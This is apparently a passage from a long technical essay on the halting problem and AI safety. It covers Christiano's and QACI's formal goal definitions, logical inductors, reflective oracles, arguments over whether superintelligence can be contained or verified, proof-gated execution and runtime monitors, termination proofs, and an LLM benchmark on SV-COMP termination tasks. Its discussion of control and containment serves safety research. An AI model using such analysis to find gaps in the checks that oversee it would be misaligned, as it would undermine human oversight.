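The AI can influence U even though the definition takes no input, because H can simulate our world, including the AI, and base the number on what the AI does. This is also a reason not to run the definition. Even with enough computing power, the AI might reach a simulation of itself running the definition, which would reach another such simulation, and so on, like the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma that simulate each other.

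Christiano considered what should happen if T enters an infinite loop. In a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong thread *formalizing value extrapolation*, he says that "some care" is needed because the person might accidentally hang the terminal, "with catastrophic consequences". He explains in the thread that T could let any program run for, say, a million years before stopping it. But he also wants the person to be able to eventually run programs that need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, so no fixed step limit can apply to all programs.

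He adds that a complete safety net would run into self-reference problems. If T had a command that could always tell whether a program on T would run forever, a program could apply the command to itself and do the opposite, as in the diagonal argument. One commenter therefore suggested keeping the step limit and adding a halting oracle that answers each question in a single step. There is no contradiction if the oracle answers only questions about ordinary programs, which cannot consult it. T would always stop, and the person could still find out what very long programs do. The AI would have to reason about a device that nobody can build, but the commenter thought this would add little to the AI's existing difficulty.

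None of these remedies involves proving that a program halts. They rely on a clock, an oracle or a careful user.

Even if every program on T halts, U might never arrive. Another commenter points out that a person with unlimited computing power and complete control of their surroundings would be strongly tempted to put off the task forever. A limit on the whole process would force an end, but the choice of limit might change the answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticizes the proposal for replacing the question of what is right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has useful intuitions.

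### Knowing what a computation would return

According to Christiano, an AI that maximizes U doesn't have to know U exactly. People who read the definition can be fairly sure that U would be low if the AI tortured anyone. An AI that reasons as well as they do can reach the same conclusion.

A critic in the thread objected with a modified definition that replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the scans that nobody can feasibly reverse. The modified definition starts with a brute-force search that recovers the scans from the hash. This gives the same U, and people who know where the hash came from are as sure as before that torture would score badly. But an AI that has only the formal definition cannot work this out. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow people's models of one another, or ask people directly. The critic doubted that asking would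 work, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

The objection seems right about the definition alone. The AI needs evidence about where the definition came from, and has to connect this evidence to a mathematical fact it cannot check. Another worry in the thread is that the AI might try to compute U anyway and use up the universe's resources.

Christiano claimed only that his definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He never considered it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

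### A question put to the past

Leake and Persson, at an organisation called Orthogonal, define a goal without a separate model of a brain. Their proposal, QACI (for "question-answer counterfactual interval"), uses a real event in which someone receives a computer file containing a question and later saves an answer. The definition then works like this:

1. Consider all possible computational universes, and look in each for the question file.
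2. Replace the question with another of the same length, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions.
3. Follow the altered universe forward until an answer file appears.
4. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score.

The final goal averages over many hypotheses about which universe is ours and where the files are. The AI guesses which action has a high score, and people carry that action out.

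The definition uses pairs of programs to locate a file. One program separates the file from the rest of the world, and the other puts a changed file back. For such purposes, Leake and Persson define a class of "always-halting, always-succeeding, deterministic programs", called total programs here. The definition also gives less weight to programs that take longer.

A program belongs to this class if it always halts, whether or not anyone can prove it. An AI that counted only programs with a termination proof would therefore have a slightly different goal.

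QACI also covers answers whose text does not evaluate to an object of the right kind. The result is an empty set, and the answer contributes nothing to the goal. This presumably includes answers whose evaluation would never finish.

Under the definition, every answer carries a signature that people can compute but the AI is meant to be unable to, perhaps because it takes a quantum computer. Computing the signature should also take longer than the programs that locate files have time for, which makes it harder for such a program to fabricate an answer instead of finding one. So even if the AI knew exactly which programs halt, it would still have to guess at its goal.

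### Prices for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory does not explain how to guess whether a program will halt. If a program halts, the statement that it halts is a theorem, and the theory requires every theorem to have probability 1, so a perfect reasoner would have to be certain of it from the start. A real reasoner needs a way to be, say, 70% sure that a program halts and to revise that estimate after more thought, without new observations.

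*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the share's price on day n is 70 cents, the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day is 70%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps publishing new theorems.

The traders are all the trading strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. An algorithm whose prices satisfy it is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed one whose calculation for each day halts.

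To see how this leads to good predictions, suppose that the programs p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on all halt, but the market keeps pricing "pₙ halts" at 50 cents on day n. A trader can buy a share, wait until the theorem prover has traced the run, collect a dollar and buy another. The trader makes 50 cents each time and can repeat this forever, which the criterion forbids. So the price of "pₙ halts" on day n must approach a dollar as n grows, even if pₙ takes far longer than n days to finish.

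Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about halting. In each, a program must be able to write down the n-th item on the list in polynomial time:

```
all pₙ halt:                 price on day n of "pₙ halts"                    → $1
all qₙ provably never halt:  price on day n of "qₙ halts"                    → $0
no qₙ ever halts:            price on day n of "qₙ halts within f(n) steps"  → $0
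```

In the last line, f can be any computable function, and there need not be a proof that the programs never halt. The result holds because "qₙ does not halt within f(n) steps" always has a proof, which is a record of the first f(n) steps. That record may be impossibly long. If f(n) is 2↑↑n, nobody could run the programs for that many steps, even for quite small n, but the prices still approach zero. This is close to what an AI needs when deciding whether to wait for a program.

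A logical inductor treats halting soon and halting at all differently, as the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF illustrates. Suppose ZF is consistent and the theorem prover works in ZF. For every computable f, the probability the inductor assigns to "the machine halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero as n grows. But the probability it assigns to "the machine halts" approaches some value above zero, because a logical inductor never becomes certain that a statement is false unless the statement can be disproved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes the first result as learning to trust that a formal system will remain consistent for any specified finite time, although the system cannot prove its own consistency.

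Logical inductors also handle cases without a usable pattern. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a third of the programs on a list halt within their limits and no efficient method predicts which ones, the price of "the n-th program halts within its limit" approaches 33 cents.

### How long it takes to learn

All these results describe what happens eventually. If someone replaces the prices of the first million days with nonsense, the sequence still satisfies the criterion, so the theory guarantees nothing about a particular program on a particular day. An AI whose goal is the output of one enormous computation needs a good estimate of that output while it still has decisions to make, and no theorem guarantees that it will have one by then.

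There is also no general method for finding out how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement, a day from which the statement's price stays within 10 cents of its final value. Then someone could write a program q that looks up the price of "q returns 1" on that day, returns 0 if the price is above 50 cents, and returns 1 otherwise. Since q halts, the theorem prover eventually proves what it returns, so the final price is $1 if q returns 1 and $0 if it returns 0. In either case, the price on the chosen day was at least 50 cents from its final value, which contradicts the assumption that it was within 10 cents.

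Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their algorithm wastes resources, has poor convergence bounds, and has no method for choosing which questions are worth working on. Even an efficient version would give only probabilities. An AI that is 99.9% sure a program will finish within a minute should still set a timer, because about one such program in a thousand will run longer.

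### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Logical inductors can have accurate beliefs about their own prices. An example is the statement "on day n, the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true, so traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above, the statement would be false, so they would sell it. The prices of such statements therefore approach 50 cents, where neither buyers nor sellers can profit.

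Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, used randomness in a similar way to let programs ask questions about each other. An ordinary halting oracle answers questions about programs that have no access to it. A reflective oracle O also answers questions about programs that call O themselves. The programs may toss coins, and a question consists of a program M and a probability p:

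```
O(M, p) returns 1 for certain   if M returns 1 with probability above p
O(M, p) returns 0 for certain   if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p
otherwise O may answer at random
```

The program from the diagonal argument now fits on one line:

```
def q(): return 1 - O(q, 1/2)
```

The program q queries O on whether q will probably return 1, then returns the opposite of O's answer. If O always answered 1, q would always return 0, so O's answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would fail for the same reason. But if O answers by tossing a fair coin, q returns 1 exactly half the time. Neither rule then applies, so the random answer is allowed. No other probability works. If O answered 1 40% of the time, for example, q would return 1 60% of the time, and O would have to answer 1 every time.

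The drawback of this escape is that a reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem. To test whether a program halts, one could write a program M that runs it and then returns 1. If the program halts, O(M, 1/2) is certainly 1. If it runs forever, M never returns anything and neither rule applies, so O(M, 1/2) may still be 1, and a result of 1 therefore does not prove that the program halts.

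No program can serve as a reflective oracle either. If one could, a second, deterministic program could calculate which answer the oracle was more likely to give about that second program's output, and return the opposite. The rules would then require the oracle to always give the answer it was less likely to give, which is a contradiction.

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to explain how agents can be ordinary parts of each other's environment. Classical game theory starts with a list of players, but in the real world other agents are physical objects like any other. With a reflective oracle, an agent can model its environment as a program containing other agents that use the same oracle, and choose the action with the best expected consequences. These agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect,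 even against a copy of themselves, whereas two copies of FairBot find a proof and cooperate. Using an oracle to predict each other is therefore not enough for agents to cooperate, because cooperation also depends on how they use the predictions.

Reflective AIXI, the variant of AIXI that uses such an oracle, belongs to the same line of work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles for games in which players learn about each other. A player has a "grain of truth" if its hypotheses give positive probability to what the other players actually do. This is hard to achieve when all the players are learning, because each player's hypotheses must include learners like itself, but a shared reflective oracle makes it possible. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who notices that an opponent usually chooses rock will choose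 paper instead of choosing at random, but players with a grain of truth eventually settle close to a Nash equilibrium.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable, though not all. The 2025 paper takes this to make it "at least distantly plausible" that something like them could exist in the real world. A more practical difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can behave differently where O may answer at random, so two players with different oracles could mispredict each other. The paper describes the assumption that they share one as hard to justify.

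## Does the halting problem rule out verifying an AI?

A reflective oracle may answer randomly when asked about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, but people deciding whether to let an AI system run need a definite answer. Several papers argue that the halting problem makes such an answer impossible to get, and the best known of them concludes that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent AI.

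### Harm that waits for a program to halt

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. Containing it requires a control strategy that stops R from acting if it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. They assume that people can state such a strategy precisely, although nobody has a formal definition of harm. The strategy depends on a function Harm(R, D) that always halts and correctly determines whether running R on D harms humans.

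To show that there is no such function, they use this program:

```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

T can be any program and I any input. Running T is harmless because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so any harm must come from the harmful routine, which runs only if T halts on I. Harm(halt_harm, (T, I)) therefore returns true exactly when T halts on I, and anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem.

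The proof is correct and is essentially Rice's theorem applied to harm. It works for any definition of harm that some program can satisfy after running another program, and for any checker that is a program, however intelligent.

The theorem is about all programs, but an inspector has only one AI to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that R can simulate any other program. If the AI follows any instructions in D, D may contain `halt_harm` together with some T and I. No algorithm can then determine, for every D, whether this one AI will do harm.

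### Simulating anything without harming anyone

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied a month later in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. In response to the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program, they say engineers could build one that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

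That answer is a larger concession than necessary. AI agents that write software run code that nobody has examined, so a ban on arbitrary subroutines would exclude many systems that people already build. But the ability to run any program does not by itself make harm undecidable. If we delete the last line of `halt_harm`, the remaining program can still simulate every Turing machine, and no algorithm can tell in general whether it will halt. We can still prove in one sentence that it never harms anyone, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running T has no effect on the outside world.

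The undecidability arises only when a harmful action depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. A designer may be able to prove what a program can do to the world without knowing much about what it computes. On a real computer, T may not be isolated, but that would be an engineering failure unrelated to the halting problem. A harder problem is that an AI that only simulates is useless unless people act on its results, and then it is no longer isolated.

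### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Harm has to classify every program correctly. An inspector can do something much easier, which is to refuse:

```
def gate(program, proof):
    if proof is a valid proof of "program never does harm":
        run program
    else:
        refuse
```

The gate always reaches a decision, because a proof checker always halts. If the formal system is sound and the formal statement captures the harm people care about, the gate never lets a harmful program run. The proof only has to rule out harm, so a harmless program that runs forever can pass. Whoever wants the program to run has to supply the proof, so the gate doesn't have to search for one.

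Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case we would have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true of a checker that must classify every program as harmful or harmless. The gate can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it will refuse some harmless ones.

`halt_harm` shows which ones. If T runs forever, the harmful routine never starts, so the program is harmless. If T is an empty endless loop, the proof is trivial and the gate lets the program run. If T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the gate refuses the program, although it is harmless if the conjecture is true. If T is the 748-state machine that searches ZF for a contradiction, and ZF is consistent, the program is harmless but ZF cannot prove it.

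Nobody needs any of these programs, so refusing them does no harm. Refusing a useful program is a real loss, but the builder can often change the program instead of continuing to look for a proof. For example, the builder could add a short routine that inspects every dangerous instruction before it runs and blocks those that break a rule. The builder then has to prove only that the routine works and that the rest of the program cannot bypass it. Nobody has to predict what the rest of the program would try to do, because the routine enforces the rule as the program runs.

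### A program that runs its own checker

For any particular checker, one can write down a harmless program that it must refuse. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, turn this into a theorem about AI systems, using strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may say "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
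- A system has *human-level reasoning* at a task if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

According to the theorem, an accurate and trusted system does not have human-level reasoning. A system lacks human-level reasoning if there is even one instance it can never solve. The earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used "safe" for "accurate" and "AGI" for human-level reasoning. "Safe" meant only that the system makes no false claims, but the wording made the theorem sound as if it were about dangerous AI.

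Suppose that A is an accurate system that judges whether programs always halt, and that A itself always halts. Consider this program:

```
def g():
    if A(g) == "always halts":
        loop for ever
    return 0
```

If A output "always halts" about g, g would loop forever and A would be wrong. So A never outputs that, and g halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A cannot output the correct answer. Denying g access to A would not help, because g can contain its own copy of A's code.

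The full proof also covers a system A that sometimes runs forever. It constructs a program D, which takes as input another program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. D first checks the record, which takes finitely many steps even if A does not always halt. If the record is genuine and ends with A's answer that P always halts, D runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's result. If A is accurate, D always halts, but A cannot give that answer about D. If it did, D could be given its own text and the record of that answer, and it would have to return something different from what it returns.

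Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result about harm, for a system A that always halts and does no harm itself. Their proof uses a program that does harm if A calls it harmless and otherwise does nothing. An accurate A never calls this program harmless, so the program never does harm. Most people would still want a checker to reject it.

Allowing uncertain answers does not avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan call a randomised system A calibrated if, whenever it has some probability p of answering "halts", the program it is judging halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. They write a program that runs A many times on the program's own text, loops forever if A answers "halts" in more than half of those runs, and otherwise stops. Any positive rate of answering "halts" would make A badly calibrated, so a calibrated A never gives that answer, even though the program then halts with a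 probability of at least 99%.

The humans' advantage in these results is smaller than it looks. Their proof assumes that A is accurate, and if it isn't, g may run forever. If g waited for a particular mathematician's verdict instead of A's, she could not truthfully announce that it halts, though her colleagues could. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans are superior. They note that an improved system could solve g, but someone could then write a new g for that system.

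### What an agent can prove about itself

People might also want an AI to verify itself. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains a theorem that he published in 2006 about an agent A, which may be a human or a machine, and a piece of software S. Roughly, it says:

```
If    A can correctly deduce correctness-related properties of S,
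then  A can correctly deduce that S lacks A's capability
      for solving halting problems.
```

To deduce something correctly, A must produce certain proofs in a suitable formal system. The properties in question concern how well S solves halting problems. S lacks A's capability if A correctly settles, by a proof, at least one halting problem that S does not settle correctly. The theorem does not assume that A is infallible, which Charlesworth regards as an important advantage over earlier attempts to apply Gödel's and Turing's results to intelligent agents.

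Now let S be A itself. If A could deduce the required properties of itself, it could correctly deduce that there is a halting problem it both settles correctly and does not settle correctly. That is impossible, so no agent can deduce those properties of itself. Using a thesis by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, Charlesworth concludes from this that neither people nor machines can fully comprehend themselves, in a strict, deductive sense of "comprehend".

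The Löbian obstacle similarly prevents a system from approving an exact copy of itself. Charlesworth's theorem is much less restrictive when the verifier and the software are different. It implies that the verifier can do better on at least one halting problem, but the software may be far better at everything people want it to do.

### The claim that alignment is impossible

A much broader claim reached the press in 2026. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* reported that an AI whose behaviour perfectly matches human values is "formally impossible". King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* announced that a sufficiently general AI will inevitably explore behaviour that nobody predicted. Both described *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues,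 2026), whose abstract claims a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable.

An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues from the halting problem. An agent simulates a program M on an input x. If M halts, the agent's answers settle on a constant value, and if M runs forever, they keep changing. An algorithm that could always determine whether an agent's answers will settle could therefore determine whether M halts, so no such algorithm exists.

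This much is correct, and the construction resembles `halt_harm`. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also conclude that the question is undecidable for any agent based on a language model, and that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason. Neither conclusion follows. An agent that always gives the same answer settles. Even the agent that simulates M is easy to steer. If we stop the simulation after a million steps and make the agent repeat its last answer from then on, its answers settle whatever M would have done.

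Settling is also different from alignment. An agent might settle on terrible advice, or keep producing new, harmless jokes forever. Even if no algorithm can recognise every aligned system, some systems could still be aligned, just as many programs run forever even though no algorithm can recognise all of them.

The *Supplementary Information* to the 2026 paper gives a second argument, based on Gödel's theorem. An AI that can run any program and reasons in a formal system will meet true statements that it cannot prove in that system. It must then rely on heuristics or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. An AI limited to Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, would be predictable but too weak for general intelligence.

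The argument leaves out the possibility that a program can return "don't know". It also conflates a formal system with the programs that use it. Lean's axioms are far stronger than Presburger arithmetic and leave many true statements unproved. Yet a Lean proof checker, bugs aside, is entirely predictable, since it accepts a text if every step follows the rules. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) draws a more modest conclusion from undecidability and proposes building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt.

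### Would a capable AI have a proof?

Requiring verification would be of little use if it ruled out every AI worth having. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They say a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that people have already verified an operating system, but accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

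The theorems do not show whether capable systems can be verified. Their proofs use programs that refer to their own checkers or contain an arbitrary halting problem, and an AI need not resemble either kind.

The evidence from small Turing machines is mixed. Alfonseca and colleagues used them to show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs. In 2021, there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed ran forever but could not prove did so. Blanchard and colleagues have since determined whether each five-state machine halts, so a proof may exist even if nobody finds it for decades. But nobody has yet determined whether the Goldbach machine, which has only 25 states, halts. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from settling all machines of a given size, but it means that the method must grow more complex without limit as the machines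 get larger.

These Turing machines are also an unusual sample, because nobody designed them to be understood. An engineer who writes a program usually has some reason to think it works, and a proof can build on that reason. A trained neural network is more like the Turing machines, since training finds weights that perform well without producing an argument for why they do. So the success with operating systems may not carry over to neural networks.

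Better proof search may help with part of this, but it needs an exact statement to prove. No such statement exists for "this system never harms humans", and Panigrahy and Sharan also note that safety is hard to specify formally for complex tasks. This difficulty would remain even with a halting oracle.

### Machines with finite memory

Unlike a Turing machine, which has an endless tape, a real computer with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible states. If it receives no input while it runs and uses no randomness, each state determines the next. So after 2^b steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for 2^b steps.

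The diagonal argument fails here because the checker is bigger than the machines it checks. It needs room for the machine's memory and for a counter that goes up to 2^b.

For real machines, however, the method takes far too long. At 10^18 steps a second, a checker that started at the Big Bang would by now have gone through every state of a memory of about 118 bits, or fifteen characters of text. A one-kilobyte memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

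Often the checker can stop much sooner. It can run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other, and compare their states as they run. If the program loops, the two copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time. This takes at most about three times as many steps as the program takes to first repeat a state. If the program halts, the check still takes at least as long as running it.

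Checking all inputs can take far longer than any single run. Suppose a program reads 100 bits and always stops within 1,000 steps. Trying all 2^100 inputs would take about 40 million years at 10^18 steps a second. Checking is even harder for an AI that keeps receiving observations, because the checker has to find out whether any sequence of observations leads from the starting state to a harmful one. This question is decidable, since the checker needs to visit each reachable state only once, but an AI with b bits of memory may have nearly 2^b reachable states.

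A fixed number of steps, T, also makes the question decidable, even with unlimited memory. Panigrahy and Sharan show that there is no shortcut that works for every program. Let A be any accurate system, and consider:

```
def h():
    if A(h, T) == "does not halt within T steps":
        return 0
    loop for ever
```

If A answered well before T steps had passed that h does not halt within T steps, h would halt in time and A would be wrong. If A answered that h does halt within T steps, h would loop forever and A would again be wrong. So A must either say "don't know" or spend nearly T steps on the question. Those who trust A can prove that h does not halt within T steps, and the length of their proof does not depend on T.

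Deciding whether a program halts is therefore possible when memory is finite, but the general method usually takes far too long. For a particular program, a proof can still avoid that computation. The countdown from 10^100 needs only a few hundred bits of memory, but the general method would take 10^100 steps to establish that it halts, while a proof takes one sentence.

### What a designer has to give up

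For programs with unlimited memory, the theorems rule out a checker that always answers, approves every harmless program and never approves a harmful one. Allowing the checker to run forever on harmful programs does not make it possible. If such a checker eventually approved every harmless program and no others, we could run it alongside an isolated simulation of the program and wait until either the checker approved the program or the simulation did harm. One of the two would always happen, so we could decide whether any program is harmful, which contradicts the theorems.

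Halting on a single input is easier to verify than a requirement that something must never happen, because running the program can confirm that it halts. For such a requirement, the designer has to accept either letting some harmful programs through or rejecting some harmless ones. A designer who demands a proof chooses the latter. How many useful programs are rejected depends on how good people and machines are at finding proofs, and on whether the builder wrote the program with a proof in mind.

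## How are termination proofs found, and how often?

Most termination proofs, like the argument about the countdown loop, rely on a quantity that falls on every pass of the loop and cannot keep falling forever. Computer scientists call this quantity a ranking function. In the countdown loop, it is the counter.

A ranking function f assigns a whole number to each state of the program, meaning the current values of all its variables. Whenever the loop starts a pass in state s and ends it in state s′, two conditions must hold:

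```
f(s) ≥ 0
f(s) > f(s′)
```

The values have to be whole numbers because fractions can keep falling without ever reaching zero, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a good example:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    while b > 0:
        a, b = b, remainder of a divided by b
    return a
```

Starting from 1,071 and 462, Euclid's algorithm produces the pairs 462 and 147, then 147 and 21, then 21 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 21. The ranking function is b, the second number in the pair. Each new b is the remainder from dividing by the old one, so it is never negative and always smaller than the old one, whatever the starting numbers.

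This also gives a time bound. If b starts at 462, it can fall at most 462 times, so the loop makes at most 462 passes. Every two passes reduce b to less than half its value, which lowers the bound to at most 17 passes.

### When one number is not enough

Here is a loop inside another loop:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = read_sensor()
    while y > 0:
        y = y - 1
```

Suppose the sensor always returns a whole number immediately. Then the pair (x, y) works as a ranking function if we compare pairs in dictionary order, by x first and by y only when the x values are equal. Neither variable works alone, since x stays the same during the inner loop and y jumps up at each reading. If x starts at 2 and the sensor returns 3 and then 500, the pair goes through (2, 0), (1, 3), (1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 500) and on down to (0, 0). Each jump in y uses up one unit of x, so y can jump only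 finitely many times.

No single whole number can replace the pair. Suppose a function f had the value N at (1, 0), just before a reading. If the sensor returned N + 1, the inner loop would make N + 1 passes, and f would have to fall on each one, so it would be below zero by the last pass. The program always halts, but for the same reason we can't calculate a limit on its running time from its starting values.

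Sometimes the difficulty is that the useful quantity rises before it falls:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

One loop subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y on each pass. From x = 1 and y = −3, x takes the values 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1 and −3, where the loop ends. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, show that no function of the form ax + by + c falls on every pass. They instead use a ranking function with two phases, in which −y falls until it is negative and x falls from then on. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, treat almost the same loop, with the sign of y reversed, and need only a single formula. Adapted to this version, the formula is (1 − y)² + 2x, which falls by exactly one on every pass (18, 17, 16 and so on), so a search that allows squares can succeed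 where one limited to linear functions fails.

### Loops without a known ranking function

If a program always halts and its state determines its next step, it has a ranking function, namely the number of passes it has left. Knowing this doesn't help find a proof. Li and colleagues note that searching all possible ranking functions would be as hard as deciding termination itself, so practical methods search a restricted class.

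The best-known loop that defeats them all is three lines long:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    else:          n = 3 * n + 1
```

The Collatz loop halves n when it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 when it is odd, and stops at 1. Starting from 6, n goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 passes to reach 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured in the 1930s that the loop reaches 1 from every positive starting number, and computers have confirmed this for all starting numbers up to at least 2^68, about 3 × 10^20. Nobody has found a ranking function for the loop. The number of remaining passes would be a ranking function, but only a proof of the conjecture would show that this number exists for every n.

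Some programs also have a ranking function that people understand but a particular formal system cannot use. Reuben Goodstein described one in 1944. It writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. It then replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, it reaches zero after five subtractions. Starting from 4, it takes more than 10^121,000,000. Goodstein proved that it reaches zero from every starting number, using a ranking function whose values lie in an ordering much longer than that of pairs or triples of whole numbers. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program always reaches zero. A system that required a termination proof in Peano arithmetic would therefore reject Goodstein's program, while one that used ZF set theory could accept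 it.

### How a tool searches

Automatic tools usually start from a template with unknown coefficients. For the countdown loop, the template might be f = an + c. The value falls by a on every pass, so a must be positive, and an + c must not be negative while n is positive. A constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying such conditions, might return a = 1 and c = 0. When a loop has only linear conditions and updates, a method by Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko always finds a linear ranking function if one exists. If none exists, the tool can try pairs, phases or polynomials, but each richer template makes the search larger. If the tool runs out of templates or time, it reports "unknown".

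A prover needs to split larger programs into parts first. Medley and Manolios describe how the theorem prover ACL2s does this for functions that call themselves. It works out which calls can follow which, then tries to show that any endless sequence of calls would make some quantity fall infinitely often and never rise. If it can't show this for one of the loops, ACL2s presents that loop to the user, who can suggest a ranking function.

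To prove that a program can run forever, a tool looks for a set of states that the program can enter but never leave. For example, a loop that adds 2 to x while x is even will never end if x starts even, because x stays even. In *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024) note that for programs with unlimited memory, no search procedure can confirm every case in which a program can run forever, or every case in which it always halts.

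### Predicting whether a program halts

Tools for this task compete every year in SV-COMP, the International Competition on Software Verification. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models the termination problems from the 2025 competition. These are 2,328 programs in the language C, about two thirds of which halt on every input. The models had to answer "halts", "can run forever" or "unknown", and the competition's rules determined their score:

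```
correct "halts"                                +2
correct "can run forever", valid witness       +1
correct "can run forever", invalid witness      0
"unknown"                                       0
wrong "can run forever"                       −16
wrong "halts"                                 −32
```

A witness is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. The penalty for one false "halts" answer cancels out sixteen correct ones, so guessing is a poor strategy.

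Sultan and colleagues scored the model's single answers. They also scored a more cautious method, in which they took ten answers from the model and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed. The verification tools' scores come from the competition.

| System | Single answer | Ten answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool, first place) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
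| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (tool, second place) | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (tool, third place) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum was 4,079. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, would have finished just behind the winner without any training or instructions tailored to the problems. The comparison is not quite fair, because the tools had 15 minutes on four processor cores per program, while the models ran on much more expensive hardware.

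Longer programs were harder for all the models. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to halt averaged 4,422 tokens (words or pieces of words), and those it wrongly judged to halt averaged 13,492. Sultan and colleagues do not claim that length itself causes the errors. GPT-5 made hardly any mistakes on ordinary loops and recursion but failed on 15% of one group of programs that run several threads at once.

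The models' witnesses were much less reliable than their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, its witness passed the check only 41% of the time, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about the same. GPT-5's witness graphs were always in the correct format, so the errors were in their content. Sultan and colleagues used only one checker, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does, so an official entry might have done somewhat better.

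Part of the difficulty seems to be the graph itself. Sultan and colleagues also asked three models for a formula describing the inputs on which a program runs forever. One example loops while y is positive, setting y to −x − 1 if x is negative and lowering y by one otherwise. The right formula is "x < −1 and y > 0", because each pass then sets y to the same positive value. On 40 short programs, the models found the exact formula on 82% to 87% of single attempts, but a valid graph on 75% to 80%.

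### What a verdict is good for

The competition's rules did not require a proof for the answer "halts", and the only proofs the models supplied showed that programs can run forever. Hutter's algorithm M considers a program only once the program has a proven time bound, so neither M nor any other design that requires a proof of halting could have used any of the correct "halts" verdicts.

A design that relies on time limits can use a model's predictions about whether programs will halt. It can give more time to programs that are predicted to finish soon, and a wrong prediction wastes only the time it had set aside.

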